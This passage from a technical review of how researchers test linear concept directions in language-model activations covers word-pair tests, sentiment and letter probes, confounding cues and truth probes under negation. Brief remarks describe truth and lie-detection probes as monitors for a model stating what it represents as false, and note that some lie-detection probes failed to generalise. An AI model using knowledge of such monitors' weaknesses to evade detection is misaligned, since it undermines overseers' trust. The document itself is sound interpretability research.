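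In *Bad Seeds* (2021), Antoniak and Mimno collected seed lists from earlier studies and examined them on three sets of English texts. Researchers often reused lists made for another purpose, and features of the seeds such as frequency and part of speech could affect the measured bias.

The earlier invented example with "queen", "king", "duchess" and "duke" showed the same sensitivity, since only one of the two pairs gave a direction that separated all four words. Averaging over more words doesn't help if the whole list shares a bias, for instance if every female word on it is also a title of nobility. A second list that someone else has drawn up from the same definition is a better check.

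### Word pairs in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues applied the idea behind the analogy tests to the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For each of 27 concepts, they collected word pairs that ideally differ only in that concept, such as "actor" and "actress". Most of the concepts came from BATS. Four were pairs of languages, and one contrasted common words with rarer synonyms. Each concept had from 4 pairs, for pronouns and their possessives, to 63, for singular and plural nouns.

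This test uses the fixed word vectors γ(y) from the model's last layer, not its activations. For each concept, Park and colleagues subtracted one word's vector from the other's in every word pair and averaged the differences to get a direction. They then projected each pair's difference onto that direction, using aᵀΣ⁻¹b instead of the ordinary dot product. Here Σ is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary, so axes along which the vectors vary a lot count for less.

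Each pair was projected onto a direction averaged from the other pairs. This leave-one-out step matters when there are few pairs. Suppose n pair differences have equal length L and are all at right angles to each other, so they share no common direction. Their average has length L/√n, and each difference has a projection of L/√n onto it because it is part of the average. With four pairs, that is half the length of the difference. Leaving the pair out reduces the projection to the correct value of zero.

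For comparison, Park and colleagues took 100,000 random pairs of words and projected the difference between the words in each pair onto each direction. These projections centred on zero, while those of the real pairs were clearly larger for 26 of the 27 concepts. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". A plausible reason is that the change from a bus to its seats has little in common with the change from any other object to one of its parts.

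The result is good evidence that these word pairs share directions, but the 27 concepts are not 27 independent successes. Six of them compare four verb forms, and four compare four languages. If each verb form and each language has a typical vector, those ten concepts contain only six independent differences.

Random pairs are also an easy baseline to beat. In *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020), Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar distinguish two reasons why differences between paired words may point in similar directions. France–Paris and China–Beijing may be parallel because each country is related to its own capital in the same way. But mismatched pairs such as France–Beijing and China–Paris may also point in roughly the same direction, because countries lie in one region and cities in another. Park and colleagues' direction is the same however the words are matched, because the average of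 the differences equals the difference of the averages. Re-pairing the words at random within each concept would show how much the correct matching adds to the alignment.

Parallel differences do not imply that a threshold works. If "actor", "actress", "king" and "queen" score 1, 2, 3 and 4, the female word is exactly 1 higher in both pairs, but no threshold separates the female words from the male ones. The best threshold classifies three of the four words correctly.

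Park and colleagues also tested a direction on activations. They projected the final activations from several hundred French and Spanish Wikipedia passages onto the French/Spanish direction they had found from word pairs, and the two languages separated. The male/female direction did not separate them. This control is valuable because it shows that not every concept direction separates the two languages.

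### The same test on 28 pairs of languages

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, repeated the test on three newer models: Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. They took four Germanic and four Romance languages and fitted a direction for each of the 28 language pairs and for three concepts unrelated to language. As before, they used only single-token words, left out each word pair in turn and compared the results with random word pairs.

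For most of the language pairs, the word pairs aligned with their direction, though less cleanly than for simple concepts such as male/female. Alignment was weaker between closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish, whose word pairs aligned only slightly more than random pairs. As with Park and colleagues' concepts, one typical vector for each of the eight languages would give only seven independent differences, so the 28 results are weaker evidence than 28 independent results would be.

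The results for off-target directions were less reassuring than in LLaMA-2. French and Spanish passages overlapped on the male/female direction, as expected, but separated to some extent on the Italian/Portuguese direction. Marinov and colleagues attribute this to structure that related languages share. Testing the Italian/Portuguese direction only on Italian and Portuguese would not have revealed that it also responds to differences between French and Spanish. Directions involving German also overlapped with the direction for capital letters, which is unsurprising because German capitalises all its nouns.

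Adding these directions to the models' activations shifted the relative probabilities of the paired words as expected, but gave little control over the text the models then wrote.

### From 55 adjectives to real film reviews

Tigges and colleagues made the fullest attempt to extend a finding on words in their 2023 study of sentiment in the GPT-2 and Pythia model families. They placed adjectives and verbs in the sentence "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", followed by the start of a conclusion for the model to complete. They fitted sentiment directions to the activations at 55 adjectives and kept 30 others for testing. In GPT-2 small, five methods gave similar directions at the first layer, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.024 with any of them.

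K-means directions correctly classified every held-out adjective and every verb in most layers. These scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The percentages for GPT-2 small are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that some were calculated from as few as 12 examples. The verb also comes after the adjective and always has the same sentiment, so "enjoyed" can be classified correctly just because its activation contains information from "incredible" earlier in the sentence. In GPT-2 small, accuracy on verbs was 83% before the first layer, where a verb's activation can't yet reflect other words, and 100% right after it.

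A harder test was to classify adverbs in a different sentence template, about how a traveller walked to their destination, using the direction found from adjectives. Accuracy reached 95% after the eleventh layer of GPT-2 medium but stayed close to 50% at many layers of GPT-2 XL, so the direction did not carry over reliably.

The earlier accuracies of 78% to 89% on ordinary web text are high for directions fitted to a few dozen adjectives, but they cover only the 0.1% of tokens with the highest scores and the 0.1% with the lowest. They show that a very high score usually means a positive word, but not how many positive words get a very high score. Tigges and colleagues also sampled tokens across the whole range of scores. GPT-4 called most of those in the middle neutral, which fits a direction that runs from negative to positive, though the researchers gave its labels only a cursory check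 by hand.

Another test measured whether the scores follow a word's meaning in context. In "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it", the scores for "fail" and "doubt" start negative but become positive after several layers. Across 27 such examples, between 78% and 100% of the scores flipped from one side to the other. A direction that only responded to a fixed list of negative words would not produce these flips, so this small experiment is more informative than a test on another list of adjectives.

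The next test was causal. Patching along a direction d replaces an activation's score with the score from another text and leaves everything else as it was:

h_new = h − (h·d)d + (h′·d)d,

where h′ is the activation from the other text. In the three-coordinate example, patching "queen" (2, 5, 1) with the score of "king" gives (0.92, 5, −0.44), whose score is 0.2 instead of 2.0. Tigges and colleagues exchanged scores between positive and negative texts in Pythia-1.4b and counted how often the model's verdict flipped. For real reviews they used 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews with human labels, keeping only phrases that the model had classified correctly.

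| Method for finding the direction | Extreme web tokens correct | Negated words flipped | Verdicts flipped, template | Verdicts flipped, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 86% | 96% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference in means | 80% | 89% | 82% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 100% | 86% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 78% | 96% | 73% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 81% | 78% | 73% | 12.3% |
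| Random direction | – | – | 0% | 0.6% |

Distributed alignment search, the first method in the table, trains the direction so that patching along it changes the model's output as much as possible. This partly explains its lead in the causal tests, although it was trained only on the template and still did best on real reviews. Logistic regression was the best detector on web text, but patching along its direction flipped only about a sixth of the verdicts on reviews. The two columns come from different models, so they are only loosely comparable. Still, accuracy on words was a poor guide to how much a direction would affect the model's output on real text. All the patching figures are for the best layer, which favours every method somewhat.

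Letting the search use more dimensions did not help on real reviews. It flipped 53.5% of the verdicts with one dimension, 49.0% with two and 39.4% with three.

*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Hollinsworth, Tigges and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing the sentiment direction from every token cut accuracy on reviews from 100% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing it only at commas cut accuracy to 82%. A comma has no sentiment of its own, but these models gather the sentiment of the preceding phrase there and use it later, so a test that reads activations only at sentiment words misses it. In short stories about people who love or hate parties, swapping the activations at the commas changed Pythia-2.8b's answer about as much as swapping those at the phrases themselves. When 22 irrelevant tokens followed each phrase, the full stop at the end of the phrase mattered 15%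 more than the phrase itself.

Tigges and colleagues were unsure that they had found a universal sentiment direction. They suggest that it might be only the main component of several directions that the model uses for different tasks, and suspect that it could be split into more specific kinds of sentiment. They also found a direction for emotionally charged words in general, whether positive or negative. Adding the sentiment direction to it gives a "positive" direction, and subtracting the sentiment direction from it gives a "negative" one, so they consider it poorly defined whether the model has one two-ended direction or two separate ones. They warn that small data sets combined with many settings and measures make it easy to tune an analysis to its own test, and that distributed alignment search may overfit. These doubts are justified, because the evidence supports only the claim that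 the direction carries a good part of the sentiment information in these models. Tests on single words would not have been enough to establish that claim.

### A test over a whole vocabulary

Some concepts allow a far larger word test because every token has a factual label. Kaushal and Mahowald tested whether a token's vector encodes which letters the token contains. The answer is not obvious, because a model receives "cat" as a single unit rather than as separate letters. For each letter of the alphabet, they trained a small neural network on models' input vectors for tokens, which don't yet include any context.

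Their design avoids most of the problems of short lists. They included every token made up of ordinary letters and, for each letter, balanced the tokens that contain it with those that don't. They put all forms of a word in the same set, so that the probe could not recognise "jumped" in the test set after learning "jump" in the fitting set. As a control, they repeated the test with random vectors. For GPT-J, a model from 2021, the average F1 was 93.7, against 48.4 for the control. A probe given only grammatical features, such as part of speech, beat the control but scored well below the probe given the real vectors, so the fact that many adverbs end in "y" explains only part of the result.

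The control also helped in interpreting a second task, in which the probe had to decide whether one token was contained in another, as "ome" is in "some". Random vectors reached an F1 of 70, because short strings such as "en" occur inside other tokens more often than strings such as "emies", and the probe could learn which ones were common. GPT-J's score of 87 therefore looks less impressive than it would if random vectors had scored 50.

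*Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings* (2023) reports that a linear probe for each letter did nearly as well as Kaushal and Mahowald's nonlinear probes. To predict a token's first letter, the study fitted one direction for each letter and chose the letter whose direction was closest to the token's vector. This was right for 98.7% of 46,893 tokens. Asking GPT-J for the first letter gave the right answer for 96.7%.

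The study scored its first-letter probes on all the tokens, including those used to fit them. With a short list of tokens, that would make the scores worthless, but the study used about eleven times as many tokens as a probe has adjustable numbers, so a probe couldn't fit arbitrary labels for a common letter. It probably could for a rare letter such as "x", which begins only 78 tokens, because a direction in 4,096 dimensions could probably pick out almost any 78 tokens.

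Testing the full vocabulary also shows differences in quality between directions that a list of ten words per letter would hardly show. Of the 555 tokens that begin with "k", 546 are closer to the "K" direction than any token that doesn't. The same is true for "S" of 2,132 out of 4,266 tokens, and for "E" of only 362 out of 2,371. A threshold strict enough to exclude every wrong token would therefore find 98% of the "k" tokens but only 15% of the "e" tokens.

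After the direction for a token's first letter was removed, GPT-J still named the letter correctly for 94.5% of the tokens tested. One likely reason is that removal sets the letter's score to zero, which can still be the highest of the 26 because a token's scores for the other letters are mostly negative. Reversing the score instead made GPT-J wrong for 25% of tokens, usually because it named another letter in the word. For "hatred" it switched to "a" but still defined the word as a strong feeling of dislike. Adding the direction of a different letter made GPT-J name that letter in about 94% of trials, and in 98% once all the added vectors had the same length. *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings* concludes that the model uses these directions but must also rely on something else, and that it does not apply the thresholds the probes learned.

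### A procedure for a sound word test

The following steps deal with the problems above in the order in which they arise.

1. Define the concept in a sentence, and fix the lists before looking at any activations. Draw the words from a dictionary or a set of human ratings by a stated rule, so that mild and doubtful cases have a chance to appear. If someone removes a word later, the report should name it and give the reason.

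2. Match the two classes on frequency, part of speech, length and number of tokens. Counterfactual pairs such as "actor" and "actress" make this easier. Then train a classifier on those features alone. If it reaches 75%, the direction has to be compared with 75%.

3. Decide what to do with words that the model splits. Using the activation at the last token keeps them in the test. Whatever the choice, report results for single-token and split words separately, since the first group will contain more common words.

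4. Group the words into families before dividing them. Synonyms and words with the same root belong together, just as the two members of a pair do. Count families when working out how certain the accuracy is.

5. Use separate families for fitting, selection and testing. Repeat the fit with a second list that another person has written from the same definition, and report how far the scores and the accuracy change.

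6. Add neutral words, such as "wooden", "daily" and "northern" for a sentiment test, and report what share of them falls on each side of the threshold.

7. Add off-target words, which differ in something related. For gender these could be pairs that differ in age or rank, such as "prince" and "king". Also score the main test words along directions for other concepts. If the Italian/Portuguese direction separates French from Spanish, its name is too narrow.

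8. Put the words into sentences. Use several templates, and keep at least one out of the fitting. No other word in the sentence should give away the label before the token whose activation is scored. Include sentences that select one sense of an ambiguous word and sentences that negate it, so that the same word should receive different scores. Ten sentences with the same adjective still test only one adjective, so the number of word families remains the sample size.

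## Testing the direction on material it was not fitted on

Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the fitting examples, so a direction can classify them perfectly and still fail on other text. If all the positive examples are customer complaints and all the negative examples are encyclopedia entries, a direction for "anger" may measure informal spelling instead. The held-out complaints have informal spelling too, so accuracy stays high. Control tasks and shuffled labels don't reveal the problem either.

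The unwanted feature may be a surface cue, such as length or a typical word, or another concept that occurs with the one under test. Either way, the researcher needs material in which the feature occurs without the concept, or the concept without the feature.

### How a cue gets into the direction

Suppose a model adds a vector p to the activation when the concept is present and a vector u when a cue is present. If the cue occurs in a share q₊ of the positive examples and a share q₋ of the negative ones, the difference in means is

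μ₊ − μ₋ = p + (q₊ − q₋)u.

Let the cue occur in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, and let p and u be perpendicular with lengths 1 and 2. The direction is then p + 0.6u, and before scaling the scores are:

| Example | Share of its class | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and cue | 80% of positives | 3.4 |
| Cue only | 20% of negatives | 2.4 |
| Concept only | 20% of positives | 1.0 |
| Neither | 80% of negatives | 0 |

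A threshold of 2.9 gives 90% accuracy, and the AUC is 0.96. Held-out examples from the same source give the same figures. But among the examples where the cue and the concept disagree, every negative scores above every positive, so the AUC is 0.

A trained classifier can do this even when the component along p separates the classes perfectly by itself, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They assume conditions that favour the probe, in which the concept has its own coordinates and those coordinates alone allow 100% accuracy. The classifier maximises the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples, as logistic regression without a penalty tends to do. If the other coordinates also happen to separate those nearest examples, the classifier gives those coordinates weight, because this moves the nearest examples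 further from the boundary, and the more distant examples can move somewhat closer without becoming the nearest.

A maximum-margin classifier can rely on a cue that goes along with the concept only in the hardest examples, those nearest the boundary. Suppose the first coordinate encodes the concept, with positives at (1, 1) and (3, −1) and negatives at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). Along the first coordinate, the nearest points are 1 away from the boundary. Along (0.71, 0.71), all four are 1.41 away, so the classifier weights both coordinates equally. It then misclassifies a new positive at (1, −2). The second coordinate averages zero in both classes, so a check for an overall correlation with the label would miss the cue, and the difference in means is unaffected.

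Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tried to measure how much probes rely on such features in ResNet-50. For each of 148 kinds of object, they trained a probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected images that the probe wrongly classified as containing the object, and trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other images without the object. The second probe was trained on no images of the object, yet it detected the object with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the first. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

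They attribute much of the first probe's accuracy to features that merely accompany the object. The design probably exaggerates their contribution, because the false positives are images with high scores along the first direction, and a probe trained to pick them out will tend to recover that direction whatever it represents. The experiment does show that a probe can reach a respectable accuracy without being trained on any examples of the concept.

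### Classifiers that see only the surface

The simplest check is to train a classifier on the suspected cue, using the same examples and splits as the probe. If the cue is length, the classifier's only input is the number of tokens. For vocabulary, the usual input is TF-IDF, which counts each word in a text and gives less weight to words that occur in many texts. Braun adds the shares of digits and punctuation, the average word length, sequences of three to five characters, and the average of the token vectors before the first layer. This average records which tokens the text contains but nothing the model has computed from them.

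Word counts alone separate the two classes very well for many concepts, even when researchers have tried to make the classes alike. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to write roughly two million short stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as admitting and hiding an error. Each story is matched with one about the opposite that has the same characters, setting, genre and language. The difference in means over these stories gives one direction per pair of opposites. Yet a difference in means computed only on weighted word counts (TF-IDF) separated held-out English stories with a median AUC of 0.986. "Sorry" occurred in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. Removing the 107 most common function words hardly changed the median. Words were less informative for a few moral distinctions,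 such as egoism and altruism, where the AUC was 0.719.

Word counts distinguished texts about different mathematical concepts better than a language model's activations did. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, had a language model write up to 90 short texts on each of 136 concepts, such as "group" or "metric space", without naming the concept. For each concept, he averaged the activations at the last token of its texts and subtracted the average over all concepts. The resulting directions separated a concept's texts from all the others with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.79 across most layers of four models. The same calculation on word statistics reached an AUC of 0.98.

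This doesn't mean that the activations contain less information about the texts than word counts do, because the word statistics covered the whole text, while Gangloff read the activations at one token. When Scherbakov and colleagues averaged activations over all tokens after the first 50, their directions separated held-out stories almost perfectly. Vocabulary can be relevant to a concept, since a reader also recognises a text about groups by its words. But the 0.98 shows that vocabulary alone is enough to separate these texts, so a high AUC on them isn't evidence of anything more. Gangloff therefore compared only texts with about the same word-statistics score. The directions still separated the concepts, but with an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.64.

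A probe can outperform the surface classifier because the surface classifier learned poorly, so subtracting one accuracy from the other does not isolate the concept. A classifier with more inputs needs more examples to find the same pattern. In Braun's simulated search for benchmark questions seen in training, the surface classifier's accuracy fell from 65% to 57% as the number of surface features rose from 96 to 1,200, although the cue was equally strong throughout. The difference between probe and baseline grew accordingly. When there was nothing to find, the test based on the largest difference at any layer raised a false alarm in 3% of simulations with the 96-feature baseline and in 99% with the 1,200-feature baseline.

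A baseline with thousands of word counts and a few hundred texts may therefore be too weak for a fair comparison, and reporting a smaller one as well helps. To address this problem, Braun tested how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, because subtracting the same baseline at every layer doesn't affect those changes. On real models, however, surface differences alone made accuracy vary by up to 29 percentage points across layers, so the changes need a baseline too. With that correction, Braun found no sign that the models recognised questions they had seen.

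### Masking typical words

A more direct check is to remove the typical words and see whether the direction changes. Scherbakov and colleagues did this for ten of their pairs in Qwen3-8B. For each pair, they replaced every occurrence of the 30 words most typical of each side with a neutral noun such as "thing" or "place", then computed the direction again. The new direction's cosine similarity with the original was between 0.94 and 0.98 for eight pairs, 0.91 for universalism and 0.78 for utilitarian persuasion. Replacing 60 other words instead left the similarity at 0.98 or above.

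They infer that the directions capture the concepts and not only the characteristic vocabulary. The result rules out dependence on a few dozen words, but a story contains hundreds, and many weaker cues can add up to a strong one. Running the word-count classifier on the masked stories would test for this. If its AUC stays near 0.98, masking has removed only the most obvious part of the vocabulary cue.

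Another of their measurements leaves the same question open. In the early layers, a token's score correlated with how typical the word itself was of one side (0.36), but this correlation fell to 0.075 by the output. In the middle layers, the score instead correlated with how typical the preceding words were (0.44 at layer 22). This is consistent with the model either representing what the story is about or keeping a running count of typical words.

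### Splits by topic, template and source

A grouped split holds out a whole topic, template, language or author, so the direction can't profit from features peculiar to that group. Scherbakov and colleagues fitted each direction without one language, one genre or one of the two story-writing models, and tested it on the omitted stories:

| Held-out group | Median AUC | Cosine with the direction fitted on that group |
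|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.997–0.999 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Genre | 0.999–1.000 | 0.91–0.92 |
| Story-writing model | 0.993–0.998 | 0.87 |

The ranges cover three models. The directions changed most when the writer changed, but the AUC hardly changed, so a nearly perfect AUC doesn't mean that two kinds of material share exactly the same direction.

A grouped split removes only the cues that differ between groups. Both writers worked from the same one-sentence description of each pair, so they may well share cues, such as having characters say sorry when they admit an error. Text not written for the experiment provides a harder test. Scherbakov and colleagues searched 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 passages of web text, took the 128 highest-scoring texts (the top 0.1%) for each side of each pair, and had a language model check the passages with the most extreme scores. Between 49% and 54% of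 the texts contained a passage that clearly expressed the concept. That is far better than one would expect from random texts for such specific concepts, but a much weaker result than an AUC of 0.99.

### Examples in which concept and cue disagree

The most informative test examples are those where the cue points to the wrong answer. A yes/no concept and a yes/no cue give four kinds of example. Researchers should report the AUC for the two kinds in which the concept and the cue disagree, as well as for all four together.

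Mathematical concepts make good test cases because their definitions settle which label is right. A group is abelian if the order in which two elements are combined makes no difference. The integers under addition are abelian, but S₃, the group of the six ways to rearrange three objects, is not. Gangloff scored texts about both groups along the "abelian group" direction. The texts never named such a structure, and those about S₃ scored significantly higher. Across six contrasts of this kind, the concept directions got at most two right. They evidently measure how close a text is to a subject, such as abelian groups, rather than whether the object in the text is an example of the concept.

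A correlated concept is harder to deal with than a typical word, because nobody can mask it. Bertolazzi and colleagues studied logical validity, which depends only on whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and plausibility, which they define as whether the conclusion is true in the real world. If all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, it follows that some dogs are cats, so that argument is valid and its conclusion implausible. Their 1,280 arguments cover all four combinations, with plausible and implausible conclusions equally common. Qwen2.5-32B judged validity as follows when it answered without step-by-step reasoning:

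| Argument | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% correct | 61% correct |
| Invalid | 68% correct | 98% correct |

The model's accuracy was about 99% when validity and plausibility agreed and about 65% when they didn't. Testing only the cases where they agreed would have missed this difference.

The directions for validity and plausibility also overlap. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the difference-in-means directions for the two concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64 in the layers where adding the directions reliably changed the answers. With two other yes/no concepts used as controls, the validity direction had a similarity of 0.10 to 0.13 (being the broader of two terms) and −0.12 to −0.17 (harmlessness).

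Part of this overlap could come from the labels. Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the arguments by the model's own verdicts, which depended on plausibility. Given the accuracies in the table and that 42% of the arguments were valid, about 69% of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 35% of those it called invalid. The formula for cues gives plausibility a weight of about a third in the validity direction. Even if the model kept the two concepts on perpendicular vectors of equal length, the measured cosine similarity would be about 0.33.

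The labels can't fully explain the similarity between the directions, though. When Qwen3-14B reasoned step by step, its verdicts hardly depended on plausibility, yet the similarity was within the same range. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, plausibility also tended to influence the verdicts more when the similarity was higher. The directions might also overlap because the models are about to answer "valid" in one task and "true" in the other, and these words are close in meaning. The activations come from late layers, just before the answer. Reading them earlier, at the end of the argument, would help to rule out this explanation.

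### Cross-condition generalisation

Neuroscientists use a stricter version of the grouped split to study recordings from many neurons. They fit a classifier for one variable, such as whether an animal expects a reward, on recordings made under one condition, and test it on recordings made under another. Success suggests that the neurons encode the variable in a form that doesn't depend on the condition. The same test works for a language model's activations, with conditions such as English and French, or statements and questions.

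A small model shows what can happen. Let s be +1 for positives and −1 for negatives, and let k be +1 in the fitting condition and −1 in the new one. There are four average activations, and apart from a constant we can always write them as

s·a + k·b + s·k·e,

where a is the effect of the concept that both conditions share, b is the difference between the conditions, and e is an effect of the concept that changes sign with the condition.

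The difference in means is proportional to a + e in the fitting condition and to a − e in the new one. If a and e are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between the two directions is

(‖a‖² − ‖e‖²)/(‖a‖² + ‖e‖²).

The directions coincide if e is zero, are at right angles if a and e are equally long, and are opposite if a is zero. The vector b doesn't affect the angle between them, but it shifts all the scores in one condition relative to the other.

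When a direction is fitted on both conditions together, the e terms cancel and the difference in means is proportional to a. Suppose a has length 1, e has length 2 and the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction. The direction fitted on both conditions has a d′ of 2 in each, which gives 84% accuracy at the right threshold. A direction fitted on the first condition alone has a d′ of 4.5 there but gets most examples in the second condition wrong. So a single direction can work in both conditions even though the direction found in one of them fails in the other.

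### Truth directions and the word "not"

Research on truth has produced each of these outcomes. By 2023, several groups had trained probes that used a language model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones, which raised hopes of detecting when a model produces something it represents as false. Marks and Tegmark recount that one of these probes failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on statements containing "not". Another group's probes had similar problems.

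Negation is a good test because it reverses the truth of a statement while leaving nearly all its words in place. It also reverses how truth relates to several cues, including how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of statements and the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave to their text. It was 0.85 for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and −0.63 for the negated versions, because "France" is still the country the model rates most likely to follow "The city of Paris is not in". A direction that measured only text probability would therefore separate true from false statements well in the first set, but tend to score false statements higher than true ones in the second. As a further check, Marks and Tegmark built a set of 10,000 texts that state no facts and end in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely.

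They also plotted the main axes of variation for each set of statements. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the true/false axis for city statements pointed in the opposite direction to the axis for their negations. The two axes were roughly at right angles in intermediate layers and aligned in later ones. Statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" had opposite axes in the 13-billion-parameter model but shared an axis in the 70-billion-parameter model.

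Marks and Tegmark explain this with two features. One is truth, and the other might be close association, such as between Beijing and China. Association correlates positively with truth in plain statements and negatively in negated ones. In the notation above, truth is a and association is e. The opposite, perpendicular and aligned axes correspond to layers where e is longer than a, about as long, and shorter, respectively. The remedy is to fit on plain and negated statements together, so that e cancels. If a model had only e, nothing would remain after this cancellation, and no single direction could classify both kinds of statement.

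Inserting "not" also lengthens a sentence and shifts every later word by one position. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, controlled for this in systems that turn a whole sentence into one vector by inserting "not" into some copies of a sentence and an article such as "the" into others. With fastText, an older system, the article changed the vector more than the negation did. The same control would suit a truth direction, whose scores should cross the threshold when "not" is added and stay the same when a harmless word is added.

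Truth probes generalize better in newer models, at least in narrow tests. Gangloff tested two of DeepSeek's reasoning models on 2,604 statements of the form "x is a c" or "x is not a c", where x is a mathematical object and c a structure. For each structure, he trained a probe on the statements about all the others, then tested it on the one left out. The hardest false statements were near misses, such as calling S₃ an abelian group when it is only a group. The probe told near misses from true statements with an AUC of about 0.85 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in the 32-billion-parameter one. The same kind of probe trained on word counts scored 0.20. This is good evidence that the structures share a truth direction. It doesn't test transfer from plain to negated statements, because the training statements included both.

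Transfer between formats was weaker. Gangloff also fitted directions for whether an object belongs to a given structure, either on statements or on questions such as "Is x a c?". In the statements he read the activation at the last token, and in the questions at the name of the object. He tested each direction on objects that he had left out of the fitting. These are the AUCs for the larger model:

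| Tested on | Fitted on statements | Fitted on questions |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 0.80–0.91 | 0.66–0.73 |
| Questions | 0.60–0.70 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Texts about the object | 0.55–0.76 | 0.73–0.89 |

Each direction works best in the format it was fitted on. Part of the loss in the other format is probably due to the change in token position. At the end of a statement, the model can represent whether the claim is true, but at the object's name in a question, the structure the question is about hasn't appeared yet, so the activation can only reflect properties of the object.

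Chat formatting by itself seems to matter less. Scherbakov and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same stories in five formats, including plain text, a user's message and the assistant's answer. The average cosine similarity between the resulting directions was at least 0.92 for every pair of formats. Directions for moral and emotional contrasts, such as comforting and tormenting, changed least, while those for how an answer is put together, such as verbosity, changed most. But this test varied only the format, whereas a real conversation also changes what the text says and who is saying it. The lie-detection probes for Llama 3.3 70B were tested under changes of that sort, and two of them did poorly on most other test sets.

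### Has the threshold moved, or has the direction failed?

When accuracy drops on new material, the AUC within that material shows why. The table uses the model with a, b and e, and assumes that the direction has a d′ of 2 in the fitting condition and that the threshold does not change.

| Change in the new condition | AUC | Accuracy | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 84% | Direction and threshold both carry over |
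| All scores rise by two standard deviations | 0.92 | 58% | The threshold has moved |
| a and e are equally long | 0.50 | 50% | The direction fails |
| e is twice as long as a | 0.20 | 27% | The direction has reversed |

If the AUC stays about the same on the new material but accuracy falls, only the threshold needs to change. Because the threshold is a single number, a few dozen labelled examples from the new material are often enough to reset it. The result still supports the claim that one direction separates the concept in both kinds of material, though each kind needs its own threshold.

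If the AUC falls as well, a new threshold won't restore the lost accuracy. The next step is to fit a second direction on part of the new material and test it on the rest. If the second direction works, the concept is still linearly decodable but along a different direction, as with Gangloff's statements and questions. If it fails too, the concept may not be linearly decodable at that layer and token, or there may be too few examples to find the direction.

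An AUC below 0.5 means that negatives tend to score above positives. The scores still carry information, since reversing the direction's sign would turn an AUC of 0.20 into 0.80. But using the test labels to choose the sign is another fitting step, and the reversed direction would fail on the material it was originally fitted on. A reversal usually suggests that the direction tracks a cue or a second concept whose relation to the label has changed. Negation, for example, can change how association relates to the label.

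Small samples also produce AUCs below 0.5 by chance. If the scores are unrelated to the label, the AUC for n positives and n negatives has a standard deviation of √((2n + 1)/(12n²)). With ten of each, the standard deviation is 0.13, so an AUC anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.76 is compatible with chance.

Holding out examples can also cause a reversal. Suppose each object appears in one true and one false statement. If the true one is in the test set, only the false one remains for fitting, so a classifier that learns how often each object's statements are true gets every held-out statement wrong. This is one possible reason word counts scored as low as 0.20 in Gangloff's test.

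All these diagnoses require a separate AUC for each condition. If a direction has an AUC of 0.92 on plain statements and 0.08 on negated ones, the AUC for an equal mixture can be 0.5, the same as for a direction that carries no information. A shift in scores between conditions also lowers the combined AUC, but by less. If the AUC is 0.92 in each of two conditions and scores are two standard deviations higher in one of them, the combined AUC is 0.84, although the direction works equally well in both.

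## Whether the concept lies along one direction

A direction that separates the classes in new material may be one of many that do, and it may hold only part of the activations' information about the concept. To test this, a researcher can remove the activations' component along that direction and train a new probe on what is left. If the new probe still separates the classes, the first direction did not hold all the information.

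### Deleting a direction

Removal sets the score along a unit vector w to zero and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged:

h_new = h − (w·h)w.

In the three-coordinate example, "queen" is (2, 5, 1) and scores 2.0 along (0.6, 0, 0.8). Removing the component along that direction leaves (0.8, 5, −0.6), which scores 0. Every other word also scores 0 after removal, so the old threshold can no longer separate them, but a new probe can use other directions.

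How much it finds depends on which direction was removed. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the class means differ by (2, 0) and the two coordinates share most of their noise. Classifying along the discriminant direction, proportional to (1, −0.8), was 95% accurate, while classifying along the direction of the difference in means, (1, 0), was 84% accurate.

The discriminant direction classifies better than the difference in means, but removing it leaves more of the concept behind. Its removal leaves the axis at right angles to it, (0.8, 1). Before scaling, the class means along this axis differ by 1.6 and the standard deviation within each class is 1.71, which gives a d′ of 0.94 and an accuracy of 68%. Removing the difference in means leaves only the second coordinate, which has the same distribution in both classes, so accuracy falls to 50%.

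### Removing one direction after another

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, removes its direction, and repeats both steps on what remains until no linear classifier does better than guessing the more common class. For a yes/no concept, each round removes one dimension.

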